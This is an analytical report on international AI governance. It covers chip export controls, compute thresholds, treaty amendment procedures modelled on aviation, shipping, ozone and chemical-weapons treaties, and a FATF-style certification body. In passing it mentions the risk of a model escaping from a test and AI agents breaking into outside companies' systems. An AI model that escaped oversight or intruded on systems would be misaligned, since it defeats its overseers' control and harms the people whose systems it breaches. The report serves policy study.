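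The US government has tried to preserve this advantage with export controls, but until recently these left Chinese companies largely free to rent computing power. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu has allegedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and that data centres elsewhere in Asia now have spare capacity.

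These controls show that one government can slow diffusion without waiting for a treaty, if its companies supply the chips. They also give China more reason to build its own separate supply. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia to run models, though it has no current plans to train on them. An international regulator that relied on American chip companies for its records would see less of China's computing each year as Huawei's production grew.

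### Uranium and chips

Opponents of an "IAEA for AI" often point out that a bomb needs scarce, detectable material such as highly enriched uranium, while software does not. Afina and Lewis accept that training an AI model can take a supercomputer, but stress that developers increasingly design the resulting products for mass use. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (2026) adds that controls on AI's physical inputs are not fully effective either. Within a year of the United States tightening its chip controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was supplying Huawei's phones with chips that the controls were meant to stop it from making.

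Supporters of an agency reply that advanced chips are scarcer than nuclear technology. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, notes that there is only one TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading chips, and only one ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce them. By contrast, nine countries have nuclear weapons. Large data centres are also hard to hide, and FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as a form of independent verification.

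Each side describes a different stage of AI development. Controlling chips is useful while a company is training a model, because training takes a great many of them in one place. The comparison with uranium fails once the model is trained, because every additional bomb takes as much uranium as the first, while an additional copy of a model takes only storage space and enough chips to run it. A chip regulator could therefore affect who trains new models, but it could not recall a model that had already spread.

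Brundage thinks inspectors could keep track of the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, since each involves an investment of billions of dollars, but that the top 100 would be much harder to track and the top 1,000 harder still. Counting chips also would not reveal whether a company had switched off an important safety feature. He suggests that some dangerous changes might take only hours or minutes. By contrast, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a weapon, so that other governments would have time to respond.

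### Non-proliferation, verification and monopoly

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares three arrangements that states might choose if AI became important to military power.

| Arrangement | Who may develop advanced AI | What others need to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | A few major powers | Chips and technology crossing borders | Leaves the major powers free to take risks |
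| Verification | States and companies, within agreed limits | What happens inside data centres | Major powers have no clear record of accepting it |
| International monopoly | One international body | Whether anyone else acquires the essential inputs | A state that captured the body would gain great power |

They consider non-proliferation the easiest to set up. It protects the position of the states that have to enforce it, and watching goods cross a border is less intrusive than watching what a rival does at home. Countries outside the club would need compensation, perhaps access to advanced models over the internet, but not the models themselves. Open-weight release undermines that offer because it gives everyone the model. China would presumably belong to the club, and, according to Brookings, many of its companies publish their models to win users at home and abroad. Those companies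 would have to give up this business strategy as well as accept a security rule.

Non-proliferation also works best if the danger levels off. Once a nuclear power could survive an attack and strike back, more warheads added little to its security, so Washington and Moscow could agree to limit their numbers. If each more powerful AI system brings a new advantage, even the members of a non-proliferation club will keep taking risks.

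Verification deals with that problem by limiting the leading powers too. Emery-Xu and his co-authors argue that an inspector would have to detect cheating early enough for other states to stop it before the balance of power shifted. They therefore expect simple prohibitions, such as a ban on any computation above a certain size, to work better than rules that separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. But better algorithms make a fixed limit on computation obsolete sooner than other kinds of rules.

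They find no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. States gave up biological weapons, but the treaty had no inspections, and the major powers had nuclear weapons that served them better. They suggest that limits could even make a race more dangerous by holding many competitors close together just short of a breakthrough.

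A monopoly would reduce the need for close inspection, since only one body could have the largest clusters. The idea is modelled on the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan to put the world's uranium and thorium, including the mines, under international control. The body might also deter rivals by being too far ahead to catch. But a lead of four to nine months would do little to deter a determined government, so this approach depends on the lead growing substantially. Emery-Xu and colleagues also concede that if fairly modest AI can help someone make biological weapons, a monopoly on the best models would not be enough, and states would also need worldwide verification.

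A 2024 paper concluded that it was too soon to say which international arrangement was most feasible. Open-weight releases since then have weakened the case for non-proliferation the most, because it depends on keeping the technology from outsiders.

### What a four-year wait would do

Suppose a company releases a closed model with an alarming new capability in January 2027, and governments start talks on a regulator at once. If the negotiations take four years, Guest's central estimate, the regulator could open no earlier than the day states sign, in January 2031. How long would the capability have been freely available by then?

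| Delay before an open model matches it | Freely available from | Time before the regulator opens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch AI, May 2026) | May 2027 | 3 years 8 months |
| 9 months (Tom's Hardware's forecast) | October 2027 | 3 years 3 months |
| 14 months (largest American lead over China since 2023) | March 2028 | 2 years 10 months |

In all three cases, the regulator would be far too late to contain the capability. The delay before an open model appears would have to be twelve times as long as Epoch AI estimates for the regulator to be ready by then. Faster diplomacy would not help much, because in the first two cases even one-year talks would end after the open model appeared.

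The calculation depends on developers continuing to publish their best weights, which they may not do. Alibaba has published many models but kept the larger Qwen 4 closed. Fairly few companies release the strongest open models, so a handful of governments could in principle stop most releases quickly, although they would have to act within months of the first alarm. Rival companies would still acquire the capabilities through distillation and theft, but fewer criminals or amateurs would.

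A regulator could still oversee the frontier models of its opening year. If free models trail closed ones by four months, the best free models in January 2031 would match the closed models of September 2030. Anything newer would still belong to a few companies, and the regulator could test it, require better security or investigate an accident during training. It could do this whatever had happened to the model that prompted the talks. Its rules could apply to a group that changes over time, such as the owners of the ten largest clusters and of the year's most capable models, while the police and people who defend computer networks dealt with the capabilities of 2027.

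Such a regulator would still not keep new capabilities scarce for long. If a test in January revealed a dangerous new hacking skill, defenders would have until about May to repair their systems before a free model had the same skill. That delay is useful, and UK AISI already regards it as preparation time, but the regulator would have to finish its tests within weeks. How soon others caught up would not matter for risks that arise inside the leading companies, such as a model escaping from a test.

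All of this depends on the frontier still requiring concentrated hardware in 2031. If the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would be about 116 times bigger after four years, and very few organisations could afford one. Growth probably can't continue at that rate for that long, but even much slower growth would keep the largest sites expensive and visible. The danger to the regulator is that better algorithms could make size irrelevant. If a company with an ordinary cluster could train a model as good as any in the world, inspectors would have to watch Brundage's top 1,000 data centres, and frontier models would be beyond the regulator's reach too.

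## Changing the rules without a new treaty

A regulator that had to extend its checks from ten data centres to a thousand would need new rules, and perhaps new powers. The third premise of the objection is that it could not get them in time. That is true under many treaties, but some treaties let states change the technical rules within one to three years, without asking every member to ratify again.

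### Why old treaties stay as they are

A change to a treaty ordinarily binds only the states that accept it. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, an amendment binds even those states only after a majority of members have accepted it. In 2014, a majority was 52 of the 103 members.

In *Treaty Stasis* (2014), the US government lawyer Brian Israel argues that the older a successful treaty is, the more technology has changed since its drafting, yet the less likely states are to update it. Once they reopen the text for a small technical fix, some members will try to renegotiate other parts. If only some members accept the result, different states follow different rules. States can also avoid reopening a treaty of broad principles, because it leaves room for declarations and smaller agreements.

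States agreed on four widely accepted space treaties within about a decade. A fifth, the Moon Agreement of 1979, had only 13 members by 2014, none of them among the most active in space. The UN's space committee has since relied on non-binding texts, such as the principles on observing the Earth from satellites that the General Assembly adopted unanimously in 1986.

Brian Israel thinks this standstill can be healthy, because it often means that states value the treaty too much to risk it. Blake and Freeland (2017), however, argue in *As the world embraces space, the 50-year-old Outer Space Treaty needs adaptation* that broad principles are still necessary but no longer sufficient now that companies are active in space. They thought new binding rules were unlikely.

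An AI treaty could be harder to adapt than the Outer Space Treaty if its main text set a compute threshold such as 10^26 operations, because diplomats can't reinterpret a number the way they can a phrase like "the province of all mankind". Brian Israel also observes that the states most active in a field are usually the most comfortable leaving its treaty unchanged. The home countries of the leading AI developers might likewise be content with a threshold that no longer covered their companies.

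Shipping had the same problem earlier. Governments amended their 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973. Each amendment needed acceptance by two thirds of the members, often more states than the convention itself had needed to take effect. None of the six took effect, according to the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, in *Conventions*, its explanation of treaty procedure. In 1974 states had to write a new convention to incorporate them all.

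### Changes that take effect unless states object

The usual remedy is to put the details that will need changing in an annex that is easier to amend than the treaty itself. Aviation has done this since the Chicago Convention of 1944, ICAO's founding treaty. Lawyers regard the convention as the first multilateral treaty with tacit acceptance, under which a rule change binds every member that does not object before a deadline (Marciniak, 2022, *Procedura milczącej zgody (tacit acceptance)*).

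#### Aviation annexes

ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, most of them in 19 annexes. A panel of experts usually drafts a change, a technical commission reviews it and consults governments, and ICAO's council of 36 states adopts it by a two-thirds vote. Members then have at least three months to register disapproval. A majority can block the change, but this had never happened in over 70 years, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A state that does not want to comply can notify ICAO of a "difference" between its own rules and the standard.

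On 18 March 2024 the council amended the annex on international helicopter flights. States had until 22 July to disapprove the change and were expected to apply it from 28 November (ICAO, 2024). This gap of about eight months between adoption and application is normal. But ICAO says a proposal typically takes about two years to reach adoption, so the whole process takes around two years and eight months. It can take longer if states have to change their own laws. A recent amendment that gives accident investigators unrestricted access to evidence will apply only from 23 November 2028, according to ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest*.

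ICAO can move much faster on rules that rank below the annexes. Its dangerous goods panel considered passengers' power banks at a meeting in October 2025. On 27 March 2026 the council limited each passenger to two and banned recharging them in flight. The limits took effect the same day, according to ICAO's *New power bank restrictions will safeguard international aviation*. The council could act in under six months because the limits are part of a set of technical instructions rather than an annex. ICAO's *Thirtieth Meeting of the Dangerous Goods Panel (DGP)* records that the panel also recommended changes to an annex, which had only reached a preliminary review. The council also adopted new aircraft noise standards on 27 March, but these are in an annex and apply only from 1 January 2027 (EASA's *NPA 2026-02* (2026)).

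#### Tacit acceptance in shipping

The 1974 convention on safety at sea has a similar procedure, which i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* sets out in full:

1. Any member may propose a change to the technical annex, and IMO circulates it for at least six months.
2. IMO's safety committee adopts it by two thirds of the members voting.
3. The change counts as accepted after two years, or after a different period of at least one year if the committee chooses. It fails if more than a third of members object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
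4. Six months later it binds every member that has not objected. Even then, a government can usually exempt itself for up to a year.

The shortest time from proposal to effect is therefore two years. Amendments the committee adopted on 20 May 2004 took effect on 1 July 2006. A more recent change requiring captains to report containers lost overboard took effect on 1 January 2026, according to IMO's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026*.

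#### Ozone and chemical weapons

Two other treaties go further, because a change binds every member, including those that voted against it.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members can "adjust" the limits on any chemical it already covers. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before members meet to consider it. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment binds all members six months after formal notice.

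The members first used this power in London in June 1990, under a slightly different voting rule. They had agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and now decided to end it by 2000. The adjustment took effect in March 1991. At the same meeting they brought new chemicals under control, but this required an ordinary amendment that countries had to ratify, and it took effect only in August 1992. They adopted a later amendment, on the gases that had replaced chlorofluorocarbons, in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019. Members can therefore tighten an existing limit in less than half the time they need to extend the treaty to something new.

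The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules list the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Any member can propose a change to them. The head of the OPCW has up to 60 days from receiving the proposal to evaluate it, and the executive council has up to 90 days from the same date to make a recommendation. If the council recommends the change and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved, and it binds all members 180 days after notice of approval. Without an objection, the procedure takes up to 360 days. A single objection sends the proposal to the full conference of members, which can approve it by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails.

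Members first used the procedure after someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England in March 2018 with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the schedules did not list. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding such agents that October, and Russia later made its own proposal. The conference adopted changes based on both proposals in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020. The process took about 20 months from the first proposal, even though Russia and the Western governments blamed each other for the attack.

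The convention had been in force for over 20 years without any change to the schedules, even though scientists had published accounts of the Novichoks. But using one as a weapon was illegal all along, because the main text bans any toxic chemical that a state makes or keeps for that purpose. The schedules only determine which chemicals inspectors routinely look for. An AI treaty could use the same division, with a general ban on dangerous conduct and a separate list of the models that inspectors routinely examine.

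### Framework conventions

In a framework convention, states agree on aims and procedures and leave detailed duties to later treaties, usually called protocols. Singapore called for a framework convention on AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, according to the newsletter Regroup Playbook, while Türkiye proposed a UN convention.

The ozone treaties are an encouraging example of how quickly governments can add rules to a framework convention. In March 1985 they signed a convention that required little more than research and cooperation. They signed the Montreal Protocol under it two and a half years later, and the protocol took effect in January 1989. The climate treaties were much slower. States adopted the UN's framework convention on climate change in May 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol, the first under it to require binding emissions cuts, took effect only in February 2005. The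 United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

A framework convention gives negotiators a forum, a secretariat and regular meetings, so they don't have to start from nothing. But each protocol is a new treaty and binds only the states that ratify it. For a rule that may need revision every year, a framework convention is no faster than an ordinary treaty unless one of its protocols contains a procedure like the ozone adjustments.

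### Inspection powers after Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, some of it at a site that the IAEA already visited. Under its agreements with states, the agency mostly checked material that governments had declared, so its inspectors had little chance of finding a programme that Iraq kept in other buildings.

The IAEA made some improvements without new agreements. By 1995 its board had confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections and had approved environmental sampling at places inspectors were already entitled to visit. The agency needed more legal authority to get information about every stage of a country's nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and access at short notice to any building on a nuclear site. In May 1997 the board approved a standard text for these powers, the Additional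 Protocol.

That text was not binding. Each state had to conclude its own protocol with the agency, and many needed parliamentary approval. The protocols for the EU's members without nuclear weapons took effect together in April 2004, 13 years after the discoveries in Iraq. About 140 states now have one. Iran signed in 2003 but never ratified, and it stopped applying the protocol in 2021. Because each state could choose whether to join, those hiding nuclear activities could avoid the inspections designed to find them.

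If an AI regulator began with the right to visit only declared data centres and then learned of a hidden one, a quick procedure for changing its thresholds would not help. Its founders could give it the power to look for undeclared sites from the start, as the OPCW's founders did with challenge inspections. But that would probably lengthen the first negotiation, as it did for chemical weapons.

### Changing an outdated compute threshold

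Suppose an AI treaty covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and better algorithms have made that threshold too high. The table shows how members could lower it under each of these procedures.

| Procedure copied | Who proposes | Who decides | Time from proposal to effect | Who may opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | Any member | Each member for itself; a majority must accept | No limit | Any member |
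| Aviation annex | A member or expert panel | Two thirds of the council; a majority of members can block | About 2 years 8 months | Any member |
| Shipping annex | Any member | Two thirds of those voting; large minorities can block | At least 2 years | Any member that objects in time |
| Ozone adjustment | Any member | Consensus, or two thirds with a majority in both groups | A little over 1 year | Nobody |
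| Chemical schedule | Any member | Council and silence, or the full conference | About 12 months if nobody objects | Nobody |

Even the two quickest procedures might be too slow if members set the new threshold too high. Suppose that in January 2031 one government learns that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations can guide a novice through making a virus, and proposes lowering the threshold to 10^25. Under a copy of the ozone procedure, members vote in July and the change takes effect in January 2032. If the compute needed for a given capability still fell sixfold each year, developers could by then build an equally dangerous model with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the new threshold. Under the shipping procedure, which takes two years, they would need only 5.6 × 10^23 by the time the change took effect.

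The proposal should therefore target the level of compute that will matter from when the change takes effect until members next expect to revise it. To remain useful for a year after January 2032, the threshold would have to start at about 5.6 × 10^23. That would cover many harmless models, so the duties on developers just above the threshold would need to be light, perhaps only a standard test.

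Members could also agree on several reductions in advance. The Montreal Protocol, for example, sets dates by which each group of countries must cut its use of certain chemicals by a given percentage. A compute threshold might fall by a fixed factor every January unless members voted to stop it. If members deadlocked, the threshold would keep falling instead of staying where it was, as it would under an ordinary procedure. The factor would be a guess, and estimates of the yearly improvement vary widely, but correcting a wrong factor would be easier than negotiating each reduction separately.

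#### Who could block the change

The voting rules would need more adaptation than the timetables. In shipping, countries with half the world's merchant tonnage can block an amendment. If an AI treaty applied the same rule to computing power, the United States could block any change alone, since it has most of the world's AI computing power. China could not, and would be unlikely to join on those terms. If the treaty counted only the number of countries objecting, a third of the members could block a change even if none of them had a frontier developer.

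The ozone treaty's two majorities look more promising. An AI treaty might require a majority of the states with very large computing clusters and a majority of the rest. But if only the United States and China were in the first group, a majority would mean both of them, and each would have a veto. They may well insist on a veto anyway, but at least they would have to use this one openly, at a single meeting with a fixed date. Under an ordinary amendment procedure, a state can block a change for decades by not ratifying it.

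#### The European Commission's power

The EU already has a quicker procedure for changing its own compute threshold of 10^25 operations. Under the AI Act, the European Commission must amend the threshold when developments such as algorithmic improvements make this necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission first consults experts from the member states. After it adopts a change, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. If neither objects, the change becomes law throughout the EU, and no member state can opt out.

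At a sixfold yearly improvement, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about a third in three months, so the new threshold would still be fairly accurate when it took effect. The Commission also needs time to prepare a change, and it has not changed the threshold so far. But it can act on a dangerous model below the threshold, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel, and it can update the criteria for doing so.

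The EU can act this quickly because its members have already accepted a common parliament, court and executive. An international regulator would have none of these, so few governments would give its staff the same freedom. But governments might let a technical body move the threshold for one stated purpose, within a range set in the treaty, if members could overturn its decision within three months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted an agreement that includes a broadly similar body.

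### Reviews and expiry dates

A review clause requires members to meet periodically and consider whether the treaty still works. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention do this every five years, most recently in November 2022, and since 2002 they have also met annually between reviews. Wasil and colleagues find that the convention, which has three full-time staff, has nevertheless struggled to deal with advances in synthetic biology. If a review ends without agreement, the old text stays in force, so members who like it have no reason to compromise.

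Meeting more often would do little to solve this if any member could still block a decision. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on exports of weapons and sensitive technology, revises its control lists every year, which ought to be frequent enough for AI, but every decision needs consensus. After invading Ukraine, Russia used its position to obstruct updates, and other members imposed controls outside the arrangement.

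An expiry clause has the opposite effect, since the agreement ends if members do nothing. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, entered into force in 2011 for ten years. The two governments extended it once, for another five years, but did not agree on a successor by the deadline. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 because of Western support for Ukraine, and by 2024 it was refusing further talks.

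An expiry date may still suit some AI agreements. Bearce and his co-authors found that states reach agreements with an end date about twice as quickly as those without one. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, argues that the aim should be to gain time for research on controlling advanced AI, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, rather than to delay such systems permanently. On that view, a fixed-term agreement could last long enough.

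But losing a whole regulator because its members missed a deadline would be a disproportionate way to remove one outdated threshold. The founders could make the inspectorate permanent and let only its thresholds expire. If members failed to agree on a replacement, a stricter threshold would take effect. The founders could also put an end date on the power to change the rules. The Commission's power to change the AI Act's threshold lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either of them can revoke it at any time.

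### Will states accept quick changes when they matter?

A recent dispute in shipping suggests that states are most willing to let rules change by tacit acceptance when little is at stake. In April 2025, IMO members approved draft rules that would set a fuel standard for ships and charge them for greenhouse gas emissions above a limit. They planned to adopt the rules that October as amendments to the main treaty on pollution from ships, to take effect by tacit acceptance in late 2027.

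The US government opposed what it called a global carbon tax and threatened the supporters with tariffs, port levies and visa restrictions. At the October meeting, it also proposed that the rules bind only states that explicitly accepted them (Wittels, *Washington Moves to Weaken IMO Climate Plan with Last-Minute Rule Change*, 2025). Many members supported the idea, according to the shipowners' association BIMCO (*The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting*, 2025). Because the draft's fixed dates assumed tacit acceptance, requiring explicit acceptance could have made some duties due before the rules were in force. Members never voted on the question. They voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi motion to adjourn for a year (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*, 2025).

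They did not adopt the rules in December 2026 either. Delegates agreed only on an outline for a new text. They will negotiate the text next April, and it would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned. IMO's secretary-general said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines and verification (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). Tuvalu's transport minister said his country would consider going to the International Court of Justice (WSOC-TV, *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, 2026).

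Lowering a compute threshold looks more like a routine technical change than imposing a worldwide charge on shipping. The charge would have created a fund collecting vast sums, and several states doubted that it belonged in a pollution treaty. The procedure can save members from ratifying again, but they still have to agree to the change. A threshold that suddenly covered a country's most valuable companies could provoke a similar fight, particularly if developers that crossed it needed permission to continue.

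Ordinary work at IMO continued during the dispute, and the rule on lost containers took effect between the two failed meetings. But the dispute delayed three uncontroversial amendments that members had bundled with the climate rules. BIMCO called them "hostage" amendments. An AI regulator should keep disputed changes separate from routine ones, such as replacing a test that every model now passes.

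#### Opt-outs

States agree to tacit acceptance partly because they can usually refuse a particular change. Before ICAO adopted one aviation amendment, the European Union (2026) planned not to register disapproval but to notify ICAO of any differences between EU law and the new standard. One country's exceptions leave most flights unaffected, but an opt-out by the United States alone could remove most frontier models from the scope of an AI rule.

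The shipping convention has a partial remedy. Members that accept an amendment need not recognise safety certificates on that subject from a government that objected to it, so the owners of that government's ships may have difficulty in foreign ports. Members of an AI treaty could similarly refuse to recognise safety certificates from a country that kept the old threshold, and require new tests before its companies sold models to their citizens. This would put some pressure on developers who depend on foreign customers, but it would not affect models that a company or an army used only at home.

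#### Capture by the industry

A quick procedure gives a lot of influence to whoever drafts the proposals, because most governments stay silent. No majority of governments has ever rejected an ICAO amendment, perhaps because the drafts are good or perhaps because few officials read them closely. In AI, many of the people who understand frontier training work for the developers, and only the developers know exactly how much compute they have used. Developers also disagree about what to measure, as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic did over pretraining loss.

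ICAO reduces the problem by having separate bodies draft, review and adopt a standard. An AI regulator could do the same, publish the evidence behind each proposal and let rival companies comment on it. Companies have good reason to expose a measure that favours a rival, but less reason to object to one that favours all of them over newcomers. The regulator would need enough experts of its own to notice measures of the second kind. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a body whose only job is policing would find such experts hard to recruit.

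#### A number or a mandate

ICAO can change a standard in a few years at most, but its members needed almost a decade to add four seats to its council. According to ICAO, they signed the amendment on 6 October 2016, and it took effect on 12 June 2026, when Ecuador became the 128th state to ratify it. IMO's members adopted changes to their own founding convention in December 2021, and i-law lists them as not yet in force. The quick procedure for amending the safety-at-sea convention doesn't cover that convention's main articles, and changes to those still need acceptance by two thirds of its members.

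How quickly members could change a rule in an AI treaty would therefore depend heavily on where negotiators put it. If the main text said that the regulator covers models "above a level of training compute" and an annex set the level, members could lower the level within a year or two but might need ten years to replace training compute with test results or a company's total computing capacity. Negotiators could avoid this delay by stating only the regulator's purpose in the main text, such as preventing AI models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction, and putting both the measure and the level in an annex.

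Governments would be slower to sign such a broad text because they could not tell which of their companies it might later cover. The money-laundering task force was able to widen its rules within weeks of September 2001 partly because those rules were not based on a treaty. Negotiators who want a treaty could limit the annex in other ways, for instance by permanently exempting small developers or by requiring a larger majority to change the measure than to change the number.

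## Starting without a treaty

Some researchers propose that governments set up an AI regulator without a treaty, as they did with the Financial Action Task Force on money laundering. The founding governments would issue a political declaration and begin hiring, without waiting to negotiate and ratify a binding text.

### Trager's standards body

The fullest recent case for this comes from Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Writing in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, Trager (2026) sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development. He proposes an organisation that leaders or ministers would found by declaration, and thinks they could build it within months. It would work roughly like this:

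1. The members agree on public safety standards. These might ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require outside evaluation of the rest. AI could develop its own successors only under strict supervision, with a way to stop it.
2. Each member writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulators apply them to companies.
3. The organisation assesses whether each country has done this, certifies those that have and lists those that have not.
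4. Members trade AI technology only with countries that meet the standards.

Officials could assess a country by reading its laws, without sending foreign inspectors. American statutes and executive orders, for example, would show whether the United States makes companies report AI incidents. Members would enforce the standards through the trade restrictions. They could refuse AI products from companies whose supply chains run through badly regulated countries, and refuse to send those countries chips, cloud services or the most capable models. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print circuits on chips, Germany optical equipment, and South Korea memory chips.

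The organisation would also need to know what companies were doing. *“Сив списък” за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of the article, explains that firms renting out servers and chips would analyse the activity on their systems and report violations, much as banks report suspicious payments. Since every member would impose the same duty, providers need not worry about losing customers to less strict rivals. The reporting would work best for developers that rent their computing power. Google and Meta own large data centres, so they would be reporting on themselves.

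Trager worked out much of the design three years earlier with Harack and other colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They argued that the organisation should certify countries and leave companies to national regulators, so that governments with leading laboratories would worry less about foreign officials learning trade secrets. They also suggested certifying only countries that write the trade restrictions into their own law. Sanctions normally fail because each government waits for others to act first. Under this rule, the restrictions would apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing them.

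The 2023 proposal recommended that states agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit that November, so the deadline would have been May 2024, but no such agreement followed. Without a treaty, governments don't have to wait for ratification, but they still have to want the body. Trager might reasonably answer that governments have more reason to want it since AI agents began breaking into outside companies' systems in 2026.

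### The Financial Action Task Force

Trager's main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. G7 leaders founded it in July 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, and it published its first forty recommendations nine months later. It began with 16 members and now has 40, including every major financial centre. About 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

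FATF assesses countries' laws and regulators but does not inspect banks for violations. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. Countries on the grey list have promised to fix the problems and report on their progress. The blacklist is for the worst cases, and members must apply extra checks to transactions involving those countries. Most of the punishment comes from banks. A bank that mishandles a high-risk client risks fines in the billions and losing the relationships it needs to make dollar payments, so many banks stop doing business in blacklisted countries. Greylisted countries pay more for finance and attract less investment.

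Some parts of this system were much quicker to build than others. FATF adopted its rules on terrorist financing on 31 October 2001, seven weeks after the 11 September attacks. By then it had twelve years of experience, and a 1999 UN convention had already defined the offence. But FATF didn't publish its first list of uncooperative countries until June 2000, eleven years after its founding. If an AI body opened in 2027 and developed at the same pace, it would start listing countries in 2038. It could probably move faster by copying the method FATF had to invent, but members would still have to agree to use it on one another.

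Country reviews are slow as well. FATF and its regional partners took about a decade to complete their last full round, and the next is supposed to take six years. An AI body on that schedule could certify a country's rules and not look at them again until that country's companies had released many generations of models.

#### Results and costs

Countries respond to the lists. In 2019 the political scientist Julia Morse found that listing led countries to criminalize terrorist financing sooner. Shlomit Wagman, who chaired FATF's risk group, also recommends FATF as a model for AI. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) calls it "far from perfect" but credits it with changing behaviour at scale without waiting decades for ratification. More than 120 countries have adopted a cryptocurrency framework that she helped shape.

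The effect on crime is harder to see. In 2022 FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many struggled to make them work. Ronald Pol, who studies money-laundering policy, estimated in 2020 that the whole system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances. His figure is rough because nobody knows how much criminals earn, but even if the true share were ten times as high, the system would still leave about 99% of the money untouched.

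An AI body could have the same problem. Its staff could quickly confirm that a country requires outside testing of AI models without learning whether the tests were any good. FATF began grading countries on results as well as laws only in 2013, and reviewing results takes far more work. Wagman proposes that panels of public and private experts judge AI companies and states by real-world outcomes from the start, partly because detailed technical requirements would be obsolete within months.

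Listing is also expensive for the countries listed. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that greylisting reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Banks have closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms because checking them costs more than they bring in, so aid workers and migrants' families suffer for their governments' failings. Under Trager's system, a listed country's hospitals and universities might lose access to the best models. Most of the countries at risk would have had no vote on the standards, as with FATF, whose 40 members write rules for about 200 jurisdictions. The 2023 proposal would soften this by giving poorer countries seats on the board and offering to monitor companies for them.

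#### Listing a great power

FATF's lists work best on countries that depend on foreign banks. They have been less effective against the United States. In 2016 FATF's assessors gave American rules on identifying the real owners of companies the lowest grade, but FATF never put the country on a list. Congress passed a law in 2021 to fix the problem, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from the law's reporting duty.

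The problem would be worse for AI, because the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan supply their chip industries and could in theory cut them off, but they would be unlikely to withhold supplies from the United States if Congress failed to pass an AI testing law. All three rely on American military protection, and American companies buy a large share of the chips they help to make.

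Trager would give the United States and China permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, though they would have to follow the rules like everyone else. Consensus would let either country block a standard it disliked, and probably its own listing. He expects both to join, particularly if their trading partners do, and thinks the body would be worthwhile even if they stayed out at first. While their governments stayed out, American and Chinese companies would still have to meet its standards to keep their markets and suppliers in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf.

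The FATF model looks most useful against AI havens, countries with no AI rules where companies could move their training to escape strict rules at home. Chinese developers already rent a lot of computing power abroad. Many possible havens are small or middle-sized economies that could not easily bear losing access to chips. Trager concedes that the body he proposes could not offer as much assurance as nuclear arms control does, or stop a secret state programme, unless governments also tracked chips and allowed on-site inspections.

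### What governments have built so far

Governments have already created several international AI bodies without waiting for a treaty that every country could ratify, but none of these bodies can compel a developer to do anything.

| Body | Proposed or agreed | First meeting, report or launch | Time taken | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI institutes | May 2024 | November 2024 | 6 months | Share information and testing methods |
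| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | June 2023 | July 2026 | 3 years 1 month | Publish reports; hold discussions |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2025 | July 2026 | 1 year | Support innovation and technology transfer |

#### The network of AI institutes

Leaders at the Seoul summit in May 2024 agreed to link the institutes that several governments had set up to test AI models. According to the UK government, members would share what they learned about models' abilities and risks, and monitor harms and safety incidents. The founding text, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), endorses joint research but creates no authority over companies. The network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November.

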